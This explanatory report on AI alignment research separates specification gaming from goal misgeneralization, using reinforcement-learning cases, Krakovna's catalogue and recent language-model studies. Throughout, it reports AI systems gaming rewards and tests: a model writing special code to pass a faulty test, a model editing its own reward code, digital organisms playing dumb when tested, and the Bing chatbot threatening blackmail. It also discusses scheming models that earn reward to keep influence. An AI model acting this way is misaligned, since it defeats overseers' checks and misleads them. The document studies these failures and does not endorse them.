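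The short-episode agent had received points for apples and never for a shield, so its training contained the information it needed to tell the two apart, but that information made no difference to its score while monsters were around. The agent still collected some apples, so its behaviour lay between the intended policy and one that always prefers shields.

In another grid, an agent trained in a single run that never reset earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster the more of them were standing. Under the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 percent with nine trees left, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. While the agent was still bad at chopping, improving always increased its reward. It then became good enough to clear the grid, earned almost nothing for a long time, and finally learned to leave trees standing.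 Shah and colleagues interpret the clearing as pursuit of the wrong goal, "chop trees as fast as possible". The agent may instead not have learned yet how trees regrow, and the capability condition doesn't clearly rule out that explanation.

Their language-model experiment involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3, first asking the user for the value of each unknown. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher could handle expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied. The prompt stated that the computer provides the value once it knows all the variables, but the examples fitted "ask at least one question, then answer" equally well.

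### A low score on the training reward

The CoastRunners boat went in circles because it could collect points in the lagoon, but CoinRun's reward rule doesn't explain why an agent would run past a coin worth 10 points to reach a bare wall. That behaviour depends on where the coin was in the training levels, and on which of the goals consistent with those levels the training happened to favour. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they say that a model that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on because it is pursuing something else.

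This suggests classifying a surprising behaviour by scoring it, in the situation where it occurred, with the reward used in training. A high score points to an unforeseen strategy, while a low score from a system that still acts competently points to a learned objective that differs from the reward. Scores from the training levels would not reveal that difference, because running right earned the maximum in every one. A low score can also come from a loss of competence, as with the sphere agent that got stuck when the researchers flipped its view.

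The check works best when there is a definite reward. It clearly identifies the coin agent and the anti-expert's follower as cases of goal misgeneralization. The shield collector also counts as one when compared with agents that were trained for longer. The check does not classify the yellow gem or red line cases. Gopher had no reward, so the prompt's instructions have to be used instead. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what score the human judges would have given InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting.

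### How the 2022 results have held up

Shah and colleagues reproduced the CoinRun result with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaging over ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident. Training them with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough to make them seek it wherever it was. Trinh and colleagues found the failure again in 2024 and let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved its performance, but when the method for deciding when to ask relied on the agent's internal state, the agent tended to ask only after it had made mistakes.

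The 2 percent figure does not hold for other games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of the corner maze and of keys and chests, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from none to all. With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted in both games until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay, 1 percent was enough to prevent the wrong goal.

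The same researchers tested a remedy that does not require anyone to guess the proxy. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent earned and the most it could have earned, and gives the agent more practice on them. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps returning to them. In the corner maze, every version of this method produced the right goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. However, the adversary can't replay a kind of level that it never comes across, and in keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the available reward was wrong. The method also relies on the reward being right in the rare levels that the adversary finds.

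*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) changed the description of what the maze agents learned. It examined one of the networks that Langosco's team had trained, with cheese placed anywhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner forked. Its choice was not simply random, since three distances, two from the fork to the cheese and one from the cheese to the corner, predicted it with 82.4 percent accuracy. At one layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. By changing a single activation out of 32,768, the researchers could often send the mouse to a place they chose. This network therefore pursued either goal depending on the layout, rather than always going to the corner and ignoring the cheese.

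The finding that agents prefer colour to shape has held up less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the image to the size the network receives made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference, used smaller mazes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead of red.

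Their explanation is that the network receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels, and that yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that has learned to find its target in the green channel can hardly detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, the agent detects both objects and may well pick the familiar shape. Which channel an agent relied on was arbitrary and could change with the random seed alone. The channel accounts for only part of the pattern (R² = 0.56 in a regression across agents), and some odd results remain unexplained. For example, only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent.

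Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency on average, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs held back from the fitting. Agents that had trained on a second target kept some of their attraction to features of the first. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history with a small model that simulates how the value of each feature grows. This is progress on forecasting learned objectives, though in a setting where the researchers had chosen the features.

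These experiments don't establish how often goal misgeneralization happens outside the laboratory. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and that such examples reveal little about how often it occurs.

### Language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin agent to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, although most of the report concerns much larger systems. Recent experiments with language models have produced related results that differ from the coin case in important ways.

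*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the most similar-looking case, but it is not goal misgeneralization by either definition. A language-model agent had to cross a grid by one of two equally short paths, one of which had a key that opened nothing. The key systematically influenced the agent's behaviour, which recalls the agent that hoarded keys, but both paths were optimal, so choosing either one did not hurt performance. When a locked door made the key necessary, the same agent collected it and reached the goal every time.

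*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which a model's behaviour got worse even though the feedback was correct. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test case was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the wrong one. The model wrote such code 28 percent of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them partly by hand, removed the instruction, and trained the model on them. The model then cheated more often than before on new problems of the same type. Although the solutions used for training were honest, the model had mentioned the test cases in its written reasoning for half of them, and had stated an intention to pass the tests in about a third.

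Training on the same data also made GPT-4o cheat more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a great deal, cheated less. The researchers distinguish this from goal misgeneralization because the training and test problems came from the same distribution. In CoinRun, the agent's goal went wrong only when the coin moved, whereas here the problems did not have to change. The most likely cause is that training reinforced the reasoning along with the answers.

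A third line of work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on one narrow subject makes a language model behave badly on many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) classes both this and goal misgeneralization as unintended generalization, and lists harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes and reward hacking among the subjects that have produced emergent misalignment. As in the coin case, the surprise is in what the model learned, here because the effect is so broad. But a model trained on harmful advice received bad feedback from the start, whereas the coin agent earned points only for doing what its designers wanted.

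## Sorting the recorded cases into the two kinds

Many failures are recorded in too little detail to be scored with the training reward. Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook*, teaching material from Google DeepMind, gives students a test that doesn't need a score. The test classifies a failure by whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system acts competently towards a goal.

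| Failure | Incorrect training data? | Acting competently towards a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralization | No | No |

Training data here includes the rewards or labels, so the middle column shows whether the feedback was wrong. The sphere agent that got stuck when researchers flipped its view is an example of capability misgeneralization.

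Krakovna's quiz then presents four cases, and students may answer "it depends" if they lack information. Two are easy to classify as specification gaming. The Qbert agent skilfully baited an enemy off the platform and earned points and an extra life for it, and the robot arm that flipped the Lego block was likewise skilful and rewarded. In the third case, users asked the language model GPT-3 to repeat an odd fragment of text, and it returned something else. Nobody is known to have rewarded such replies and they served no obvious goal, so the natural answer is capability misgeneralization. The fourth case is InstructGPT.

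The table has no name for a system that received wrong feedback and is also incompetent, such as a classifier that learned nothing useful from mislabelled pictures. Such failures are familiar and seldom puzzling. A bigger difficulty is that "incorrect" can refer to the feedback a system actually received in training or to the feedback it would have received in the situation where it failed. In CoinRun, both readings give the same answer because the same correct rule covers both situations. When people give the feedback, it can be correct in one situation and incorrect in the other.

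Rohin Shah, first author of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, once tested a related pair of labels on more than ten full-time alignment researchers, using imagined scenarios. *Outer misalignment* is roughly a fault in the training objective, and *inner misalignment* is roughly a fault in what the system learned from it. In one scenario, an AI writes changes to a program and earns reward when human programmers accept them. The programmers judge every change correctly during training, but after deployment the AI forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. A second scenario adds that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes only to win trust.

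Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario is the first with one more detail. If that detail is compatible with the first scenario and makes the failure clearly inner, the first scenario can't be clearly outer. The survey was small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly in discussion. Shah concluded that CoastRunners and CoinRun are clear cases, but that many other failures won't fit clearly into either kind.

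### InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting

InstructGPT gave detailed, relevant advice on stealing from a grocery store, so it was clearly competent. (The workbook uses a close variant, in which the user wants to break into a neighbour's house.) The remaining question is whether the feedback was wrong.

Shah and his co-authors suggested settling this by asking whether the labellers, the people who compared the model's answers during training, would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the advice is goal misgeneralization, and if not, it is specification gaming.

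The researchers who built InstructGPT guessed, when Shah's team asked them, that labellers' scores for the advice would have varied widely. This is plausible, because two conscientious people could follow OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first and still disagree. The counterfactual question of how labellers would have scored the advice then has no single answer. If six labellers in ten would have preferred the advice, a majority vote would classify the case as specification gaming, but another ten people might vote the other way.

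The labellers' scores also determined the implemented reward only indirectly. OpenAI fitted a reward model to their comparisons, and that model scored the answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI could in principle run the model on the advice and on a refusal to see which scores higher. The result would be definite even where the labellers disagree, but it might reflect only how the model happened to average their judgments.

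A more basic objection to the counterfactual is that feedback nobody gave had no effect on the model's parameters, so it seems odd to classify the failure by it. The alternative is to look only at the comparisons the labellers actually made. If none of them involved crime, they contained no mistake about crime, and the advice is goal misgeneralization whatever the labellers would have said. If some did, and the labellers rewarded the model for complying, the advice is specification gaming.

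This second reading has a practical advantage because it connects the label to a repair. Labellers need better instructions if the feedback was wrong, while a model that generalized badly from correct feedback needs a wider range of training requests. But this reading can't settle the case without the training comparisons, and it doesn't specify how many bad comparisons would make the feedback as a whole wrong. The case therefore stays undecided on either reading. Shah's team expected such checks to become harder as systems grow more complicated, since there will be more feedback to review and the counterfactuals will be harder to evaluate.

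### The catalogue and its companion list

Krakovna's catalogue began in April 2018 with 30 examples of specification gaming, most of them taken from several people's lists. Readers soon sent in another 20 through an online form. Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020, and AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* puts it at over 70. Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, an aggregator's page about the catalogue, puts it in the hundreds, several times Krakovna's own figure.

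The same page preserves the March 2026 version of Krakovna's introductory post, which includes the rule for admitting entries. An entry must be a solution that "literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem" as the designer intended it. The post describes specification gaming as a somewhat vague category and restricts it to clear hacks, leaving out merely poor solutions. Krakovna checks submissions against the definition and rejects behaviour that is only surprising. One reader objected beneath the post that words like "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what its user wants and decides to flout it, though the rule doesn't require the system to know this.

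In an early review of the project, Krakovna estimated that creating and maintaining the list had taken about 10 hours. Contributors had done most of the work of finding and summarizing the examples, so an entry is generally as reliable as the account behind it. Many of these accounts are research papers, but the story of an image classifier that inferred labels from where files were stored on a hard drive comes from a Hacker News comment, and that of a Roomba vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards comes from a tweet. The entry on an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge includes a warning that the supposed flaw may be an intentional feature.

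Cases of goal misgeneralization, such as the coin agent, have a separate spreadsheet. Shah and colleagues announced it in October 2022 and invited researchers to submit examples. The catalogue's header later included a link to it.

The boundary may have been looser at first. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (November 2018) described the catalogue and included a skin cancer classifier that had learned to treat lesions photographed beside a ruler as more likely to be malignant. The ruler is a clear example of a proxy, because the classifier could fail on a new patient whose lesion was photographed beside one even if all the labels had been correct. The classifier is missing from a later copy of the catalogue, perhaps because it fitted the admission rule badly.

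### Sixty-two entries by one rule

That later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. They can all be sorted by whether the behaviour scored well on the implemented reward in the situation the entry describes. Few entries give a score, so the table below counts a behaviour as scoring well if the entry shows how it helped with whatever the training, search or artificial selection favoured. The classifications are this report's own reading of the entries, not Krakovna's.

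| Verdict | Entries | Titles in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Scored well, with no software bug or unrealistic simulation involved | 31 | Bicycle; Block moving; Boat race; CycleGAN steganography; Data order (mushrooms); Dying to Teleport; Eurisko (authorship, fleet); Evolved creatures (falling, pole vaulting); Football; Gripper; Lego stacking; Line following robot; Logic gate; Long legs; Minitaur; Oscillator; Overkill; Pancake; Pinball nudging; Playing dumb; Program repair (sorting, files); Qbert (cliff); Road Runner; Roomba; Running gaits; Soccer; Tetris pass; Timing attack |
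| Scored well through a software bug or an unrealistic simulation | 19 | Aircraft landing; Ceiling; Evolved creatures (clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection, twitching); Half Cheetah spinning; Hide-and-seek; Impossible superposition; Montezuma's Revenge (key, room); Player Disappearance; Qbert (million); Sonic; Strategy game beta testing; Text generator; Tic-tac-toe memory bomb; Walking up walls; Wall Sensor Stack |
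| Scored well with a learned model or a human judge that was mistaken | 8 | Goal classifiers; Model-based planner; Reward modeling (Hero, Montezuma, Pong, Private Eye); Robot hand; World Models |
| Cannot be judged from the entry | 4 | Evolved creatures (suffocation); Go pass; Indolent Cannibals; Superweapons |
| Scored badly while competently pursuing something else | 0 | None |

Of the 62 behaviours, 58 scored well, and none is a clear case of a learned objective that differs from the reward. Sorting the 58 into three groups takes more judgement than counting them. For example, a robot arm that had to slide a block to a target on a table moved the table instead. Someone who thinks the simulated table should have been fixed in place would put this behaviour among the bugs, but it would still be one of the 58.

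Most cases in the largest group involve rules that left something out. The bicycle agent earned reward for progress towards a goal point and received no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles around the goal. A robot rewarded for staying on a track wiggled backwards along a straight stretch instead of following the curve. The Roomba's owner rewarded speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors, so it drove backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by trial and error, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked only that the output was in sorted order, so GenProg made the program output an empty list, which counts as sorted.

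Some exploits in the second group went outside the task. An algorithm that was evolved to land aircraft created forces so large that they overflowed in the simulator and registered as zero, which gave a perfect landing score. A tic-tac-toe player made invalid moves so far away on the board that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

A few of the high scorers may have pleased their designers. In the entry called Logic gate, a genetic algorithm designed a working circuit that depended on a disconnected component. In Gripper, a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had disabled forced the gripper open by striking a box. These entries are closer to AlphaGo's Move 37 than to the boat. Under a strict reading of the admission rule, they might not belong in the catalogue, but they would still count as unforeseen strategies.

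### Borderline entries

The mushroom classifier comes closest to a learned-objective case. Researchers evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but alternated the two types when presenting them. The networks used the order and learned nothing about the mushrooms. They scored well in the situation the entry describes, so by the rule above this is an unforeseen strategy. The two-question test gives a different answer if the first question is about the labels, because every label was correct.

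To keep the two failures apart, the question about feedback has to be limited to whether the system got the right feedback in the situations it actually met, which the mushroom networks did. Counting the order of the data as a mistake in the specification would restore agreement, and Krakovna and colleagues define "task specification" broadly enough to allow this, since they include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. But under that definition, putting the coin at the end of every CoinRun level was a specification error too, and the standard example of goal misgeneralization would no longer have a correct specification.

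The mushroom entry describes the networks in only one situation. If the researchers had shuffled the mushrooms and kept the networks as they were, the score would presumably have collapsed. Hackaday adds that the model was unreliable in the real world, but the catalogue's entry records no such trial. Sorting the case also depends on whether a network that kept alternating between two answers on shuffled data would be competently pursuing a goal or would just have lost its only cue. The latter seems more natural, and would make the failure one of capability.

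The image classifier that read the labels off the hard drive is a similar case, and so is the skin cancer classifier, whose reliance on rulers would have worked well on its original photographs. A reader of the Hackaday article described another, in which a network meant to find basketballs in pictures had learned to guess the top middle because so many of the photographs showed people dunking.

The text generator entry, by contrast, is clear once the stated and implemented rewards are kept apart. Researchers at OpenAI were tuning a language model when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty on straying from the original model's language, and the model produced fluent, obscene text. It competently wrote text that scored terribly on the stated reward, which looks exactly like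 goal misgeneralization. The sorting rule has to use the implemented reward because the model did what that reward trained it to do.

The same issue is less obvious in the reward model entries. In one, researchers trained a classifier on pictures of success and failure and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. A robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker moved its arm in a peculiar way instead, and the classifier put the probability of success at 1.0. Its training pictures had included no failures of that sort. In the Atari game Private Eye, a reward model rewarded actions that seemed to lead to the capture of a suspect but didn't. In both cases the reward model generalized badly, but the agent scored well on it, so the agent's behaviour counts as an unforeseen strategy.

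When a case involves a learned model of the world, it matters whether the score is measured in the model or in the real environment. In the World Models entry, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting in some runs, and that extinguished fireballs as they formed. This earned a good score in the imitation, but there is no reason to expect monsters in the real game to respond in the same way. The entry on model-based planners is about the same weakness. A planner that uses a learned model tends to pick plans that run through the parts of the world the model represents worst, and those plans score well only in the model.

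If the scores come from the real game, both of these cases could move to the row for bad scores, but they would still be poor evidence of a wrong goal. A planner that picks a route over a bridge because its map wrongly shows one has a false belief, but its destination may be the one its designers intended.

Playing dumb is the only entry that centres on a contrast between two settings. A researcher wanted to limit how fast some digital organisms replicated, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stay inactive in it, and went on replicating outside. When he randomized the test's inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some still passed. Both settings took part in the selection throughout, and the survivors did what left the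 most descendants, which was to pass the test and then replicate quickly. We therefore need not suppose that they had an objective of their own that they concealed from the researcher.

Of the four entries that can't be judged, Indolent Cannibals and the suffocating creatures come from simulations of evolving life, and neither entry mentions a score that anyone had set. In Indolent Cannibals, giving birth used no energy, and one species came to live largely by eating its young. Selection in both simulations was by survival, and counting survival as an implemented reward would add both entries to the 58. In Go pass, a reimplementation of AlphaGo learned to pass forever, but the entry doesn't mention what it gained by passing.

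The Superweapons case may not involve learning. Computer-controlled opponents in the game Elite Dangerous began attacking players with extremely powerful weapons, apparently because a networking fault let them merge the properties of different weapons. There is no sign of a reward or of training, so neither the scoring rule nor the two-question test applies.

Later additions to the catalogue are harder to sort because they involve commercial language models whose training is not public. Two concern Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which repeatedly tried to convince a user that a date in December 2022 was still in the future, and which threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar with blackmail before deleting its messages. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Strongest real world examples supporting AI risk claims* points out that these are not clearly specification gaming, since outsiders don't know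 how Microsoft trained or rewarded the model. The commenter guesses that they are unintended generalization, perhaps similar to goal misgeneralization but not quite the same. The argument about the date could also be a capability failure, in which the model simply had the wrong date. In the interview with AI Impacts, Krakovna likewise called it a judgment call whether language-model examples are specification gaming or capability failures.

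Treating such a case as specification gaming requires naming the misspecified goal that the behaviour served. For the boat, that goal is the game score. For sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, the obvious candidate is the approval of human raters. If raters preferred flattering answers, sycophancy scored well and belongs with the 58. But models may have learned some of it by imitating human-written text before raters were involved, and the reward would not explain that part.

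Power-seeking is even more doubtful. Krakovna said that it is hard to distinguish from rational action, since an agent with almost any goal may have reason to acquire resources. She said sycophancy could be considered an example, but called this debatable and thought it was probably a learned habit rather than intentional. She thought the models of the time were not goal-directed enough to demonstrate power-seeking. Classifying a case of power-seeking as specification gaming therefore requires evidence about what training rewarded, beyond the behaviour itself.

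### Why 58 to 0 is not a base rate

Krakovna's admission rule requires a behaviour to satisfy the stated objective. The coin agent's run to the wall doesn't satisfy it, so the rule excludes that case. The zero in the table is therefore mostly evidence that Krakovna applied her rule consistently. We can't infer from the table that trained systems often find unforeseen strategies and almost never learn unintended objectives.

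Even without the rule, researchers would have been more likely to notice unforeseen strategies than wrong learned objectives. An unforeseen strategy appears in training, while designers are watching, and often earns a suspiciously high score. A wrong learned objective can produce perfect behaviour in training. It shows only when someone puts the system in a situation where the proxy and the reward favour different behaviour, and none of the 62 entries describes researchers doing this with a finished system.

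Suppose, as a made-up example, that among 1,000 trained systems, 100 exploit their reward in an unforeseen way and another 100 have learned a wrong objective. Designers notice half of the exploits during training. Researchers test one system in ten in a setting that would expose a wrong objective, so they find about 10 of those. People then know of 50 exploits and about 10 wrong objectives, although the true numbers are equal. The admission rule excludes the 10 wrong objectives, leaving only the 50 exploits on the list. The list would be the same if 500 systems had learned wrong objectives, or if none had.

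The catalogue's sources skew it further, as does the appeal of entertaining stories. Twenty-five of the 62 entries come from evolutionary algorithms or simulated life, fields in which researchers commonly look at whatever did best under the selection they had set up. Twenty-four entries are credited either to Gwern Branwen's online collection or to a single 2018 paper by Lehman and colleagues on surprises in digital evolution. Krakovna attributed some of the list's popularity to the fun of reading about AI systems that cheat, and people are more likely to share a story about a pancake-making robot that throws its pancake into the air than one about a reward that was slightly off.

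The companion spreadsheet has the opposite bias, since it collects only goal misgeneralization. Many of its likely entries are experiments that researchers designed to produce the failure, and attempts that don't work tend to go unreported. Shah's team tried a number of ideas that they left out of their 2022 paper. In one, they suspected that a language model used to summarizing news might have learned the goal of stating facts about the world, and would invent some when given an essay that contained none. It sometimes did, but they excluded the example because the behaviour looked more like general oddness than the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The relative lengths of the two lists therefore reflect how the cases were collected more than how AI systems behave.

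In her interview with AI Impacts, Krakovna called the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing the length of the catalogue and similar behaviour in human institutions, and the evidence for goal misgeneralization weaker. This is a fair judgement of how well each failure has been documented. She also noted that the evidence for goal misgeneralization was so far only behavioural, based on what systems do and not on goals found inside them. But the same is true of nearly everything in the catalogue. The entries record what a system did and sometimes the reward it received, and very few include any test of what goal the system was pursuing.

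## What an exploit leaves unknown about the learned objective

One event can involve both an unforeseen strategy and an unforeseen learned objective. The CoastRunners boat's loop was an unforeseen strategy, but its high score doesn't show what goal the agent had learned. If that goal was something other than points, and nobody had listed it beforehand, the learned objective was unforeseen too.

### Rival goals behind the boat's loop

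The boat's behavior fits at least three goals it may have learned: raising its score, hitting targets, or following that particular route around the lagoon. All three would lead to the same steering in the original game, so researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching more of the same footage. They would have to change the game and see what the agent did without further training.

Researchers could test for the narrowest goal, driving the circuit itself, by moving the targets to another part of the course. An agent with that goal would keep circling in the empty lagoon, while one that pursued targets or points would go after the targets if it could find them. To tell whether an agent pursued targets or points, researchers could leave the targets in place but award points only for something else, such as passing a buoy.

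The result of that second change would be harder to interpret. A policy chooses its actions from what it observes, so if it can't observe the reward, a silent change to the scoring rule can't affect what it does. An agent that kept hitting worthless targets might be pursuing targets, or it might be pursuing points but unable to tell that the rule had changed. To distinguish these, the researchers would have to make the change visible to the agent. They could, for instance, check that it can read an on-screen score counter, then use the counter to show the change.

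The learned objective might also be a mixture. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied headed for the cheese or for the corner, depending on the layout. A boat could likewise steer towards any target in view and make a memorized turn when there was none.

Clark and Amodei mention no such test in their account of the boat. They wanted to explain how a faulty reward produced unwanted behaviour, and the score was enough for that. But without such a test, their account is not evidence that the agent's learned objective was to score points, even though the boat is the best-known example of an agent chasing them.

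### "Outer" and "inner" misalignment

Many researchers would call the boat's behavior outer misalignment, because the fault was in its training objective. Rohin Shah argued in 2023 that sorting failures into outer and inner misalignment is often confused. His informal survey showed that researchers applied the two labels inconsistently.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as good feedback. Suppose a system does the right thing in training for a bad reason, such as winning the trust of people it means to deceive, and its supervisors reward it. If good feedback only has to reward right actions, the supervisors made no mistake and the later failure is inner. If it has to reward right actions done for the right reasons, the supervisors made a mistake and the same failure is outer.

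Richard Ngo tried to avoid such problems in *Outer vs inner misalignment* by asking what caused the misbehaviour. He calls a failure outer if the main cause was wrong rewards in training, and inner if it was the inductive biases that determined how the system generalized from the rewards. Shah considers this an improvement, but objects that many failures have no single root cause.

Shah also guessed at why the survey answers were inconsistent. People may say "outer" when a story describes how training worked, and "inner" when it describes what the trained system was thinking. Most misalignment failures involve both a training process and a trained system, so the label would then depend on which one the storyteller describes. The same boat could fit both a story about the points available in the lagoon, which sounds like outer misalignment, and a story about a network that had learned to make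 one particular turn whether or not the turn earned points, which would sound like inner misalignment.

Shah would reserve the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" for parts of a plan. Developers first decide what good feedback is. Outer alignment is then roughly supplying that feedback throughout training, and inner alignment is roughly making sure that the system generalizes well from it.

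The distinction is also still partly useful for studying failures, as long as nobody expects each failure to have only one label. Ngo's two causes can explain different things about the boat. The reward explains why it circles, while inductive biases, together with whatever the boat happened to try, would explain why it learned one of the goals that lead to circling rather than another. An investigator can know why the boat circles without knowing anything about why it learned that particular goal.

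### Whether training on reward produces a pursuit of reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that an agent trained on a score does not necessarily pursue the score. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and also reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. The boat in the lagoon never faced that choice, so its behavior there doesn't show whether it was a reward optimizer in this sense.

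Turner's argument starts from the role of reward in training. The training algorithm uses reward, a number, to adjust the network so that some actions become more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing information about trash and cans at that moment, so the adjustment strengthens the computations that recognised the trash and moved the arm. Later the robot learns that the button causes these adjustments, but that gives it no reason to press the button. A robot that aims to put trash away has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

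One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. In the lagoon, hitting a target and earning points were the same event, so the reward could not favour an agent pursuing one over an agent pursuing the other. Turner adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that pursue this above all else.

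Another objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that these theorems assume conditions that real learners don't meet. Value iteration, for example, calculates how good every situation is by working backwards from the rewards that can follow it. If there were an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, the algorithm would eventually send its agent to fetch it, whereas a person who never tried the drug wouldn't receive the reward and so wouldn't learn to want it.

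Turner added in 2023 that the essay concerns only model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't have it plan with a model of the world. The argument doesn't apply to a program that searches at every step for the plan with the highest predicted reward, because maximizing predicted reward is part of that program's design.

By Turner's account, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio claimed in a talk that trained policies maximize reward by default, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A reader suggested that the two had talked past each other. Training searches for a policy that earns high reward, whether or not the policy it finds pursues reward. Turner thought Bengio had meant the stronger claim, that the policy itself pursues reward. The two claims are easy to confuse, but only the weaker one follows from how training works.

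None of this rules out that some trained systems pursue reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, sets out the case that some might. When training moves a model to an unfamiliar kind of task, habits suited to earlier tasks may be useless, but a model that works out what will earn reward can do well immediately. Training then strengthens whatever led the model to work that out. Over many different tasks, this favours general motives such as seeking reward.

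However, Mallen and Shlegeris describe two other kinds of motivation that could earn just as much reward. One is a "kludge", a collection of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each might be enough. The other is scheming, in which a model has a long-term aim and earns reward because doing so preserves its influence after deployment.

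General arguments conflict about which of these goals training will produce. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of narrow ones. There are far more possible long-term aims that lead to scheming than versions of reward-seeking, so scheming might be more likely. A model can act faster on narrow habits because it doesn't have to work out how an action leads to reward. These arguments don't establish how much each consideration matters, so they add goal hypotheses without ranking them.

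They do suggest that the boat was unlikely to have learned to seek reward. It trained on one game, where a narrow habit was enough to score well, and that training did not require it to represent a score. Language models are more likely to learn to seek reward, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins and then train on many kinds of task. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that broad training might reinforce thinking about reward, but had not yet analysed the effect of starting from a language model. Turner has since become less sceptical, partly because language models already know the concept of reward.

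A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, concedes that this way of predicting an AI's motives leaves out the AI's own reflection, an important influence on those motives.

### Testing language models for reward-seeking

In an early experiment in 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward, which they had not trained it to do. It edited the code in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials.

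The edits showed that a model can go from mild exploits to tampering with its reward, but not why it does so. The model may have sought reward, or it may have learned a habit of changing whatever file prevented a good result. The edits were rare, which fits Turner's argument but doesn't rule out reward-seeking, since a model that sought reward might have failed to notice the opportunity.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the motive more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a language model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and observed whether the model's behaviour changed to match. This is similar to changing the boat's scoring rule and informing the agent that steers it.

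The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented as fact a new belief about what the grader wanted. The documents described the grader's preferences but never how AI models behaved, so the models couldn't simply copy that behaviour. Telling a model in a prompt what the grader wanted would not have worked well, because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should do what users wanted because that was what graders would reward.

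Changing only a model's belief about the grader gave ambiguous evidence about its objective. A model that is told the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it to please the grader, or because it infers that users like it too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a coding style, the model adopted it because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply.

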